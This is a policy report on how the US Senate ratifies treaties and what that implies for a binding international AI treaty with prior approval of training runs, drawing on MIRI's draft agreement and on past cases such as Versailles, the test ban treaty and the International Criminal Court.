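# US Treaty Ratification and the Prospects for a Binding International AI Treaty

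## What a binding AI treaty would ask of the United States

A binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would legally commit governments to limiting AI development inside their borders. Under the most demanding proposals, companies would also need permission from an international body before starting a large training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model. The body could refuse even if an American company had the chips, data and money ready. No treaty in force gives any organisation that power. Whether the United States could ever agree to such a treaty depends partly on its terms and partly on the American approval process, which has stopped treaties with much milder terms.

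### Signing, ratifying and being bound

Governments usually join a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not bind the state to its terms; the legal scholar Curtis Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, calls this a "simple signature". The signing state must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification binds the state, and the interval before it gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted to give the Senate's "advice and consent".

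*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word "treaty." In international law, it covers any binding agreement between states. In American law, it usually means only an agreement approved by a two-thirds vote of the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, known as an Article II treaty. A president can make other binding agreements without that vote. A congressional-executive agreement is authorized by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and a sole executive agreement relies on the president's own constitutional powers. Article II treaties have made up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

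A political commitment, by contrast, is not legally binding. It can carry real diplomatic weight and help lead to a binding agreement later. But it does not change existing legal authority, so an American company would not break the law by starting a training run that defied the commitment.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers tend to identify these companies by the amount of computation in their training runs. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Prior approval is a rule that a training run or model release may not begin until a named authority permits it. Congress has been considering less strict rules. The FRONTIER Act,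 a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, relies on disclosure, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

One proposal for prior approval, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), is detailed enough to test against American law and politics. It contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their agreement would halt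 progress towards it until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also leave open which legal route the United States would use to join, since they call the text an "agreement" and none of the articles covers signature or ratification.

The draft sorts training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and provide all the code and supervised access to the data, and the developer must wait for approval. Article IV bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any further training of models that existed before the agreement must stay under 10²³ FLOP. The unit of computing power is Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s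 would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. A data centre with 100,000 of them would exceed the ban threshold in under three hours.

The draft agreement would forbid frontier training runs outright, because a run large enough to count as frontier training in California uses at least a hundred times the computation at which the ban begins. Prior approval would apply to mid-sized runs below the ban. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, under monitoring, but could not train larger successors. The international body could authorise exceptions to the ban, for instance for safety evaluations, self-driving cars or medical technology, and could change the thresholds.

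Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use the number of computing operations in training as a proxy. They deliberately set the ban's threshold low, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

Under the draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General tracks chips, monitors training runs, and keeps a list of permitted training techniques. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, oversees it. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so no majority could impose a new rule on the United States. The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Amendments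 to the agreement also need only the Council's consensus. The draft includes no step for approval by the Senate or any other legislature.

Individual runs follow a different procedure. American and Chinese inspectors must both be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body can separately deny a run if the developer withholds data, and can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. The United States can veto new rules on the Council, but the treaty as drafted does not let a president overrule a Chinese inspector who refuses to approve a run in the United States.

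Other designs spread this power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and other states would rotate through the remaining ten. If the agency did not respond within thirty days, that would count as approval, though it could extend the deadline. Most council decisions would need only a majority, so the United States would not face a standing Chinese veto but could be outvoted. It isn't obvious which design would be easier to defend in the Senate.

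The draft formally binds only states. The American government would have to prevent any AI training run above the limits within its jurisdiction and give the Technical Body a register of every large chip cluster within 120 days. It would also have to create or empower a domestic agency and pass statutes with penalties strong enough to deter prohibited research. If the Council called a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), the government would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but the consensus rule lets the United States block such a visit to its own territory.

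Under the agreement, any company with a cluster larger than sixteen H100s, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. The company could still own the cluster but would have to accept continuous monitoring by inspectors, cameras or power measurements. If the Technical Body could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chipmakers would face monitoring from fabrication to installation, and the Council could cap their annual output. Because the agreement places these duties on states, most would need implementing legislation, a statute that turns them into rules American agencies and courts can enforce. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 law in which Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. For the chips themselves, they suggest the government could use eminent domain, its power to take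 private property for public use with compensation.

The research rules could apply to people who have never trained a large model, such as an Nvidia engineer or a university professor. Article VIII restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include these restrictions because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by roughly a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit on computation would steadily weaken. The Technical Body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Funding, teaching or publishing research in the second category would also be banned. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

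The United States could block a Council finding against itself, but it could not block action by other parties. Article XII lets any single party act on "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence, by cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, by military strikes on AI hardware. The Council reviews the action afterwards. A state that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice and, before it goes, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would mean giving up most of its AI industry's infrastructure.

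MIRI does not expect governments to sign this draft right away, and its May 2026 *Summary* sketches a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that inspectors can verify. The early steps look like political commitments, which presidents already make without the Senate, but the difficulty comes when the limits become binding.

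### Four powers an international body might hold

A treaty could create an AI body without going nearly this far. Its powers might include any of these:

- **Publishing standards.** The body writes safety or technical rules, and each government decides whether to adopt them.
- **Inspecting.** The body sends people or instruments into facilities to check whether a state and its companies are keeping to the agreement.
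- **Certifying national regulators.** The body judges whether a country's own agency meets an agreed standard, and that agency deals with the companies.
- **Approving or vetoing individual training runs.** The body, or inspectors acting under the treaty, decides whether a particular company may start a particular run.

The MIRI draft includes inspections, approval of training runs, and binding technical standards. It requires a national agency but has no procedure for certifying one.

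Under the first three powers, an American official can still make the final decision about an American company. The fourth takes that decision away from American officials in at least some cases, and it applies before the company has done anything wrong. Because the fourth power is the hardest case, this report examines whether a treaty that includes it could survive. If one could, a treaty limited to standards or inspections should have an easier time, but the success of a milder treaty would tell us much less about one that includes the fourth power.

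An executive agreement would avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote, with legal and political problems of its own. An Article II treaty with prior approval in it would have to pass these stages:

1. The president's negotiators agree a text with China and other states, and the United States signs it.
2. The president submits it to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can send it to the floor or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) notes, simply decline to act.
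3. Two thirds of the senators present vote to consent, with whatever conditions they have attached.
4. The president accepts those conditions and ratifies the treaty.
5. Both houses of Congress pass the implementing legislation that makes its limits enforceable against American companies.
6. The treaty and the statute withstand constitutional challenges in the courts.
7. Later presidents choose to stay in, and later Congresses keep the legislation in force.

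## How the Senate consents to a treaty, and what decides the vote

Most treaties that fail in the Senate never come to a vote. The two-thirds vote comes at the end of a long procedure, and a committee chair, a majority leader or a few determined opponents can hold a treaty up well before then. A treaty that includes prior approval would have to get past all of them.

### From negotiation to ratification

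The president controls the negotiation by choosing the negotiators, instructing them and deciding whether to sign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). Senators often see the text only after it is signed. By then many governments may have traded concessions to reach it, so in practice the Senate must often accept the whole treaty or block it. A president who expects opposition can consult senators earlier or invite them to observe the talks, and the Senate has sent observer groups to important arms control and environmental negotiations.

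After signing a treaty, the president can transmit it to the Senate with a message asking for its consent, but is not required to. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), give the example of an international convention on tobacco control that the United States signed under George W. Bush. Barack Obama, then a senator, joined a letter urging Bush to transmit it, but six years into his presidency, Obama had not transmitted it either.

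Almost every treaty, whatever its subject, goes to the Foreign Relations Committee. If the committee acts, it can recommend approval, recommend rejection or send the treaty on without a view. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays with the committee when a two-year Congress ends. If the full Senate has started on the treaty but not finished by then, the committee has to report it again. According to *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* (Taylor, 2019), whose author was a lawyer for the committee in those years, the chair by custom also gets the agreement of the committee's senior member from the other party before taking anything up. Highly partisan subjects such as climate change therefore tend not to come up in the committee.

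Senators do not vote on the treaty itself at the end. They vote on a resolution of ratification, which can contain Senate conditions:

- A **reservation** changes what the United States has to do, and the other parties must accept it.
- An **understanding** states how the United States reads a provision, without altering it.
- A **declaration** gives the Senate's position on an issue the treaty raises.
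- A **proviso** deals with American law or procedure and stays out of the documents exchanged with other governments.

The Senate can also amend the treaty's text, which again needs the other parties' consent. All of these changes pass by simple majority. So if every senator voted, 51 could add a reservation that no foreign inspector may stop a training run on American soil, which would exempt American companies from prior approval. China would then have to accept the change or go without American membership. In practice, the Senate usually defeats reservations that would alter a treaty's obligations and addresses its concerns through understandings, which do not require renegotiation.

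The majority leader decides whether a treaty gets time on the Senate floor. Opponents can then filibuster it by prolonging the debate. To end the debate, supporters need cloture, a vote that takes 60 senators and limits further consideration to 30 hours. Approving a treaty takes two thirds, which is more than cloture requires. A filibuster therefore can't defeat a treaty that has the votes to pass, but it can use up days the leader wanted for other business. For uncontroversial treaties, the leader avoids most of this process by asking for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse.

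A successful vote does not by itself bind the United States. If the president dislikes the Senate's conditions, he can renegotiate the treaty, resubmit it or drop it. If he goes ahead, he signs an instrument of ratification and exchanges it with the other party or deposits it. Sometimes the Senate tells the president to wait until Congress has passed the implementing legislation. The Senate would probably want that for an AI treaty, because otherwise the United States could be obliged to China to limit training runs when no American agency had the power to enforce the limit.

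### Why the framers chose two thirds

Treaties required a supermajority even before the Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, the Continental Congress sent agents abroad to negotiate, and a treaty took effect only if nine of the thirteen states approved. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, a short history of the clause, describes how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 first considered a draft that let the Senate make treaties alone. Delegates from small states liked it because each state would have an equal say. Others wanted the executive or the whole legislature involved. The delegates compromised by giving the power to the president and the Senate together, and then required the approval of two thirds of the senators present.

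A dispute over the Mississippi River probably explains why the framers kept a supermajority requirement for treaties. In the mid-1780s, Spain offered the United States a trade treaty on good terms if it gave up its claims on the river. Northern states stood to gain from the trade, while southern states depended on the river. The northern states had a majority in Congress but not the nine states needed to approve a treaty, so the South blocked the deal. Many people, including some northerners, concluded that the supermajority requirement had prevented a bad treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 106*. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) also traces the clause to the Mississippi dispute and calls it a compromise to save the Union.

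John Jay, the American negotiator in that affair, soon afterwards defended the new rule to the voters of New York. In *The Federalist 64*, published in March 1788, he argued that treaty-making needs secrecy, speed and lawmakers who serve long enough to learn the country's interests, which a large and changing popular assembly could not supply. Some critics wanted Congress to be able to repeal treaties at will. Jay answered that a treaty is "only another name for a bargain", and no nation would make a bargain that bound it absolutely but bound the Americans only as long as they liked. If a treaty is that hard to undo, it makes sense to require broad agreement first. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own, which weakens this argument somewhat.

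Alexander Hamilton addressed the two-thirds requirement three weeks later, in *Federalist, no. 75*. Some critics wanted to require two thirds of all senators, rather than two thirds of those present. Hamilton objected that any requirement above a majority tends to hamper government and to "subject the sense of the majority to that of the minority". He thought the convention had already gone as far in that direction as it safely could. Counting absent members would make each absence a vote against the treaty, so a thinly attended Senate might need near unanimity to approve one. Neither Jay nor Hamilton explains why two thirds is better than, say, three fifths. The Mississippi affair is a better guide to the rule's purpose, which was to let a large regional minority protect something it considered vital. California is home to several of the leading frontier developers, but its two senators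 would need 32 others to join them to block a treaty if the full Senate voted.

### Who could supply 67 votes

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, it needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. If only 96 vote, 64 are enough.

Republicans hold 53 Senate seats until January 2027. Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections, which gives their caucus 56 in the next Congress (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). That total includes two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The remaining 44 seats are outside the caucus.

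Even if all 56 Democrats backed an AI treaty, it would still need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four. A treaty backed by every Republican would need 23 Democrats. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any treaty that reaches this Senate will be one he chose to send, and Democrats might be as reluctant to approve his treaty as Republicans were to approve Obama's.

Opposition to treaties follows ideology much more than state size. Critics of the two-thirds rule sometimes point out how few people the 34 senators needed to block a treaty could represent. The 17 smallest states had about 24.6 million residents at the 2020 census, or 7.4 percent of the 330.8 million in all fifty states. But their senators would never block a treaty as a group, because the 17 states include Vermont, Hawaii and Rhode Island as well as Wyoming, Idaho and the Dakotas, and about half of the 34 senators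 will sit with the Democrats. A realistic blocking group would consist of conservative Republicans, some of them from very large states. Florida's two Republican senators represent 21.5 million people, nearly as many as all 34 senators from the smallest states. Treaty supporters therefore gain little from courting small states as such, and instead need the votes of the least sceptical quarter of the Republican caucus.

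### Five contested votes

| Treaty | Final vote | For and against | Votes needed | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles | 19 March 1920 | 49–35 | 56 | 28 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 4 |
| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 |
| Disability convention | 4 December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment | 21 September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 |

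The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations, which many senators feared could draw the country into wars that Congress had not chosen. Republicans led by Henry Cabot Lodge wanted reservations to prevent that. President Woodrow Wilson refused them and told Democrats to vote against the treaty if it included them. In November 1919 the treaty failed both with the reservations and without them. On the last vote, in March 1920, the version with reservations won a clear majority but fell seven votes short of two thirds. Democrats cast 23 of the 35 votes against it, and the treaty would have passed if seven of them had switched. Wilson's refusal to accept conditions was therefore part of the reason the United States stayed out of the League.

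The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, didn't even get a majority. It had sat in committee for two years, and Democrats had been demanding a vote, when Republican leaders suddenly agreed to one on a short timetable. President Bill Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a postponement, but didn't get one. Many senators doubted that inspectors could detect small tests or that the American arsenal would stay reliable without testing. An AI treaty raises similar doubts about whether a verification system would catch a hidden training run and whether the United States would fall behind if it stopped.

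New START was an agreement with Russia to cap long-range nuclear weapons, with inspections on both sides. To win over Republicans, the Obama administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on modernising the nuclear weapons complex. The treaty passed, though Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against it. *Ratification Premium*, a study of how arms control treaties win consent, uses this case to support a wider argument that a president with a dovish reputation can get such a treaty through but has to make bigger concessions than a hawk would. If that holds for AI, a president known for pushing American AI development would have an easier time persuading the Senate to accept limits on it than one who had always wanted them.

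The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities asks countries to protect disabled people from discrimination, and American law already did most of what it requires. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate and a disabled veteran, came to the floor in a wheelchair expecting to see the treaty pass, but it fell five votes short. Taylor blames an intense campaign by outside groups, above all a homeschooling association, for persuading several Republicans to change their minds at the last minute. The campaign's main claim, which Taylor says was false, was that the treaty would interfere with parents' right to teach their children at home. Opponents also argued that it would infringe American sovereignty.

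The committee tried again in the next Congress. It held two hearings with thirteen witnesses and wrote a resolution with three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations to answer the objections. That settled the homeschooling issue, but opponents raised other arguments, and the treaty never had the votes for a second attempt on the floor. Conditions help when a senator's objection is really about the text, but much less when the senator doesn't want to be seen supporting the treaty at all. The convention also required very little of the United States, whereas a treaty that let Chinese inspectors refuse American training runs would give opponents strong objections without any exaggeration.

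The Kigali Amendment is the most encouraging of the five for supporters of binding limits. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, so it restricts what American companies may make and sell. But American manufacturers wanted it because they had already developed substitutes and expected to sell them abroad. Congress had passed a domestic phase-down in December 2020, almost two years before the vote, so joining the treaty changed little at home. Senators also attached a declaration that China is not a developing country, which addressed the complaint that China was getting easier terms.

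In the next Senate, a treaty with every Democrat behind it would need a quarter of the Republicans. Kigali won more than that share, with 21 of the 50 Republicans then in the Senate, as did New START, with 13 of 42. The disability convention won only 8 of 47, and the test ban 4 of 54. Five votes across a century are a small sample, and Republicans have changed a lot even since 2010. Still, the two successes suggest that a president would need either to offer the sceptics something valuable in return or to have the backing of an industry that had already come to support the treaty.

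### Treaties that never get a vote

Formal defeats are rare. From 1920 to 2001 the Senate definitively rejected only three treaties after Versailles, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It voted down a few others, including the test ban, but kept them technically alive through a motion to reconsider. Much more often, a treaty without enough support stayed in committee. Leaving it there spares the president embarrassment, avoids showing other governments a divided country, and preserves the chance that a later Senate will approve it.

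The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the best-known example, and probably the most useful one for AI. Besides setting rules for navigation and fishing, it gives the International Seabed Authority control over mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. A company needs a contract from the Authority before it may explore or mine there, so an international body must approve private companies' activity in advance, although only in places that no country owns. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of the mining rules. Governments renegotiated those rules, and Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994.

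The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in 2004 and again in 2007, but neither approval led to a floor vote. At times more than two thirds of the Senate supported it, according to Kelley and Pevehouse. In 2012 the committee's chairman, John Kerry, tried again, with the support of military leaders and the US Chamber of Commerce. Opponents objected to the Authority's power over American companies and to the royalties those companies would pay through it, and they collected pledges to vote no. Kerry gave up on a vote after Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire declared their opposition in July 2012, bringing the number of declared opponents to 34.

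The years before 2012 are harder to explain, because treaties that seemed to have enough votes still didn't reach the floor. Kelley and Pevehouse think this was because treaties take time away from issues that voters reward senators for working on, such as taxes and health care. A few opponents who could never win the final vote can threaten to drag out the debate, and the leader then decides that the treaty isn't worth the time. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported many treaties, said much the same in 2009 about the leaders of both parties.

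### What the statistical studies found

Kelley and Pevehouse tested this idea on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States signed after 1945, following them from 1967 onwards. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate then took two years on average, and 41 years in one case. About three quarters of the treaties eventually got through. Most were far less controversial than an AI treaty would be, so this rate is not a good estimate of an AI treaty's chances.

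Their findings on what slows a treaty down are more useful:

- **Years without a presidential election.** The Senate moved about 40 percent more slowly in these years, when it has more chance of passing domestic laws and its time is worth more.
- **Implementing legislation.** Treaties that needed a new statute took about 40 percent longer, and the delay grew when the president's party held more seats in Congress.
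- **A conservative committee chair.** Moving the chair's voting record one standard deviation to the right added nearly 40 percent to the time.
- **A strong president.** Presidents took longer to transmit treaties when their party held more of Congress and when their approval ratings were higher.

Presidents are less likely to send treaties to the Senate when they have the most votes for them. Kelley and Pevehouse attribute this to presidents preferring to use a friendly Congress to pass domestic laws. The raw difference is modest. Presidents transmitted about 16 percent of the waiting treaties in a year when their party had a majority, and 20 percent when it did not.

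Other researchers put more weight on ideology. Krutz and Peake, in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements* (2009), found that a third of the senators, or the committee chair alone, can block treaties too far from their views, and that conservative chairs cause delay. They also found that treaties took longer when the president had more support in Congress. This result puzzled them, and Kelley and Pevehouse later traced it mainly to the transmittal stage. David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman, in a 2003 article on how the Senate shapes treaties, found that conservative senators were more likely to add reservations.

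These explanations are largely compatible. Ideology determines how many opponents a treaty has, and the amount of other business competing for floor time determines how many opponents it takes to stop one. The implications for an AI treaty are mixed. It would need a large implementing statute, which would slow it down. From January 2027 a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee, and a Republican president facing a Democratic Congress will have few domestic laws to pass. Both should help a little. But Kelley and Pevehouse studied treaties that voters mostly ignored. As a State Department official told Kelley, "Treaties don't have a constituency". A treaty that could close down frontier training would have large constituencies for and against it. The majority leader would have good reason to give it floor time, and an outside campaign like the one that defeated the disability convention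 would be nearly certain.

Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) show in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* that Obama used executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but sent the Senate far fewer treaties in his first three years. They connect the decline to polarisation and conservative opposition. Peake has since written a book on the subject, *Dysfunctional Diplomacy*, and Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him describes the treaty process as on a "long, slow path to obsolescence".

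Between 1967 and 2011 the Senate approved an average of four to nine multilateral treaties a year, depending on the election calendar. Between 2013 and 2018 it approved eighteen treaties of any kind, or about three a year, by Taylor's account. Seventeen of them were narrow agreements on matters such as extradition, fishing and maritime boundaries. The Foreign Relations Committee's staff picked treaties that could pass unanimously, so that the majority leader did not have to give up any floor time, and tried to keep outside groups from noticing them. The other was Montenegro's entry into NATO, which passed 97–2. More recently the Senate approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95–1 in 2022 and a tax treaty with Chile by 95–2 in 2023. The Senate still consents to treaties that nearly every senator supports, but it now rarely approves one that a quarter of senators oppose, and an AI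 treaty is very unlikely to pass with less opposition than that.

### How the Senate affects the bargaining abroad

The need to win the Senate's vote shapes a treaty long before the vote takes place. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which the president's negotiators bargain both with foreign governments and with the people at home who have to approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

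Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how much notice inspectors must give before they enter a data centre. China will accept at most ten days, because it worries that the Americans could use a longer period to hide a training run. Fifty-one senators would accept any notice period of two days or more, but the sixty-seventh senator insists on at least seven. The two countries could settle anywhere between two and ten days under a simple majority rule, but only between seven and ten under the two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule leaves less room for agreement, but it brings any agreement closer to what the sceptical senators want. A difficult Senate can strengthen the American negotiators' bargaining position, because they can truthfully tell China that the Senate would reject five days. But if the sixty-seventh senator insisted on at least fourteen days, no treaty could satisfy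 both that senator and China.

There may well be no version of prior approval that both China and two-thirds of the Senate would accept. China would presumably want the same power over American training runs that Americans would have over Chinese ones, and the sixty-seventh senator may not accept any Chinese veto. Negotiators could not solve this by compromising on the number of days, and would have to change who makes the decision.

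Kelley and Pevehouse also doubt that the bargaining advantage lasts, because other governments stop offering concessions if the United States keeps winning them and then not ratifying. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, said in 2010 that negotiating partners had no confidence that the executive branch could get a controversial treaty through the Senate. China would have particular reason to worry about this, since the verification talks alone could require it to reveal where its chips are. One remedy is to bring senators into the talks from the beginning, including at least 11 Republicans who might vote yes. They could tell the negotiators what they would accept while the text could still change, and their presence would give the other side some evidence that the United States would ratify what it signed.

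## Three refusals: the International Criminal Court, the Kyoto Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty

The United States helped write the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Arms Trade Treaty. It signed all three but never joined any of them. Each time, a Democratic president signed and a Republican successor announced that the country would stay out. These cases can help show what Americans objected to and how far each objection depended on the treaty's text. They can't be used to estimate the odds that the United States would join an AI treaty, because they were chosen as cases where it stayed out.

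### The International Criminal Court

The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998) created a permanent court in The Hague to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Member states must arrest suspects and hand them over. The court is "complementary to national criminal jurisdictions", so national courts come first. On the day the United States signed, Clinton (2000) explained in *Statement on the Rome Treaty on the International Criminal Court* that the prosecutor can act only if the suspect's own country is unwilling or unable to investigate.

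On the eve of the Rome conference, both Congress and the Clinton administration favoured a court with the right protections, according to *The Case For Supporting the International Criminal Court* (2018). A week after the conference, David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, told senators he had won many protections, including priority for national courts, a power for the UN Security Council to halt the court's work, and protection for national security information (*Opening Statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, 1998). In a lecture the next year, he added that an American proposal had become Article 18, which gives governments a chance to investigate their own citizens when the prosecutor opens an inquiry (*U.S. Policy and the International Criminal Court*, 1999).

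He lost the argument over jurisdiction. Article 12 lets the court act if either the state where the crime took place or the state whose citizen is accused has accepted its authority. If prosecutors suspect an American soldier of killing prisoners in Afghanistan, which joined the court in 2003, the court has jurisdiction because the killings happened there, even though the United States never joined. If the soldier had killed them in Iraq, which is not a member, the court would have no jurisdiction without a referral from the Security Council. A genuine American investigation should keep the court out in either case, but the court's judges decide whether an investigation is genuine.

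Scheffer asked the conference to require the consent of both states, or at least of the accused person's own state. The other governments voted overwhelmingly not to consider his proposal. He also wanted a ten-year period in which members could opt out of jurisdiction over war crimes and crimes against humanity, but got seven years for war crimes only. The final text also banned reservations, so the Senate could not have changed how Article 12 applied to the United States by attaching one. The United States voted against the treaty with China, Libya, Iraq, Israel, Qatar and Yemen, according to ASIL's *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court*.

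The United States objected that a treaty should bind only the states that join it. Scheffer pointed out that Article 12 of the Rome Statute could even leave non-members worse off than members. A government that planned war crimes could join and opt out of the court's jurisdiction over them for seven years, while a non-member that sent peacekeepers abroad had no such option. He also feared that later amendments would add new crimes and that only members could exempt their own citizens from them.

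Supporters of the court replied that the statute puts duties on individuals, and that governments have long prosecuted foreigners without their home governments' consent. Human Rights Watch's *Stop Threatening International Court, U.S. Officials Told* (1998) cited counter-terrorism treaties that work this way and that the United States has joined. Scheffer answered that those treaties operate only among their members, and that a state's participation in an international court has to come from a treaty it accepted. The supporters' legal case seems at least as strong, since Afghanistan could try a foreign soldier for a murder committed on its territory and might reasonably delegate that power to an international court. But Washington usually negotiates agreements with host countries that keep American troops out of local courts, and Article 12 could allow the international court to try those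 troops anyway.

Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, to keep some influence over how the court developed. In his statement on the signing, he complained of "significant flaws" and advised his successor not to send the treaty to the Senate until the court's jurisdiction over Americans depended on American ratification. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, which would have received the treaty, promised in *Helms Opposes Clinton's Approval of the ICC Treaty* (2001) that Clinton's decision would not stand.

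The George W. Bush administration objected more broadly. Marc Grossman, a senior State Department official, complained that the court claimed power over Americans whose elected representatives had never agreed to it (PBS, 2002). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the court "unaccountable to the American people" and said it had no obligation to respect their constitutional rights (Garamone, 2002, *U.S. Withdraws from International Criminal Court Treaty*). The amendments to Article 12 that would have satisfied Clinton might not have satisfied Rumsfeld.

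#### Taking back a signature

On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the UN Secretary-General in a three-sentence letter that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court treaty and therefore had no legal obligations from its signature. He asked the UN to record this in its lists. The State Department released the letter as *International Criminal Court* (Bolton, 2002).

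The signature remains in place, although people call Bolton's letter an "unsigning". Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory's duty not to undermine a treaty ends once it makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the letter did. *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty* (Bradley, 2002) describes the move as an announcement of intent and quotes the letter's claim that the signature no longer created obligations. A UN human rights expert called the move unprecedented, according to *Annan regrets US decision not to ratify International Criminal Court statute* (UN News, 2011). The president needed no vote in Congress, and no rule seems to stop a later president from reversing the letter with a second one, though none has done so.

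#### From staying out to attacking the court

Congress went further than the letter with the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which Bush signed in August 2002. The act restricted help to the court and American participation in some UN peacekeeping. *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court* (Elsea, 2006) describes how it also cut off military aid to many of the court's members. The law, which critics nicknamed the Hague Invasion Act, lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and certain allies whom the court detains.

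The administration meanwhile asked governments to sign bilateral immunity agreements, promising not to hand Americans to the court without US consent. A country that signed one could escape the cut in military aid, and more than a hundred did. Human Rights Watch (2003) called the pressure a misuse of power that fell mostly on poor, weak states. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, warned Congress in 2005 that the aid cuts were damaging military ties there and that China was offering training instead. Congress repealed the ban on military aid in January 2008 (US Code, GovInfo) but left in place the power to free detainees.

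The United States later softened its policy toward the court when the suspects were not Americans. In 2005 the Bush administration let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court. In March 2022 the Senate unanimously passed a resolution supporting investigation of Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Russia, like the United States, is not a member of the court, so the legal principle that Scheffer defended in 1998 would have protected Russian soldiers too. The American objection has therefore depended at least partly on who is being prosecuted.

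The first Trump administration created a sanctions programme in June 2020, after judges at the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could reach American personnel. That September it sanctioned the chief prosecutor and one of her colleagues. President Biden revoked the programme in 2021. After the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Trump (2025) restored the sanctions in *Executive Order 14203*, accusing the court of baseless action against America and Israel.

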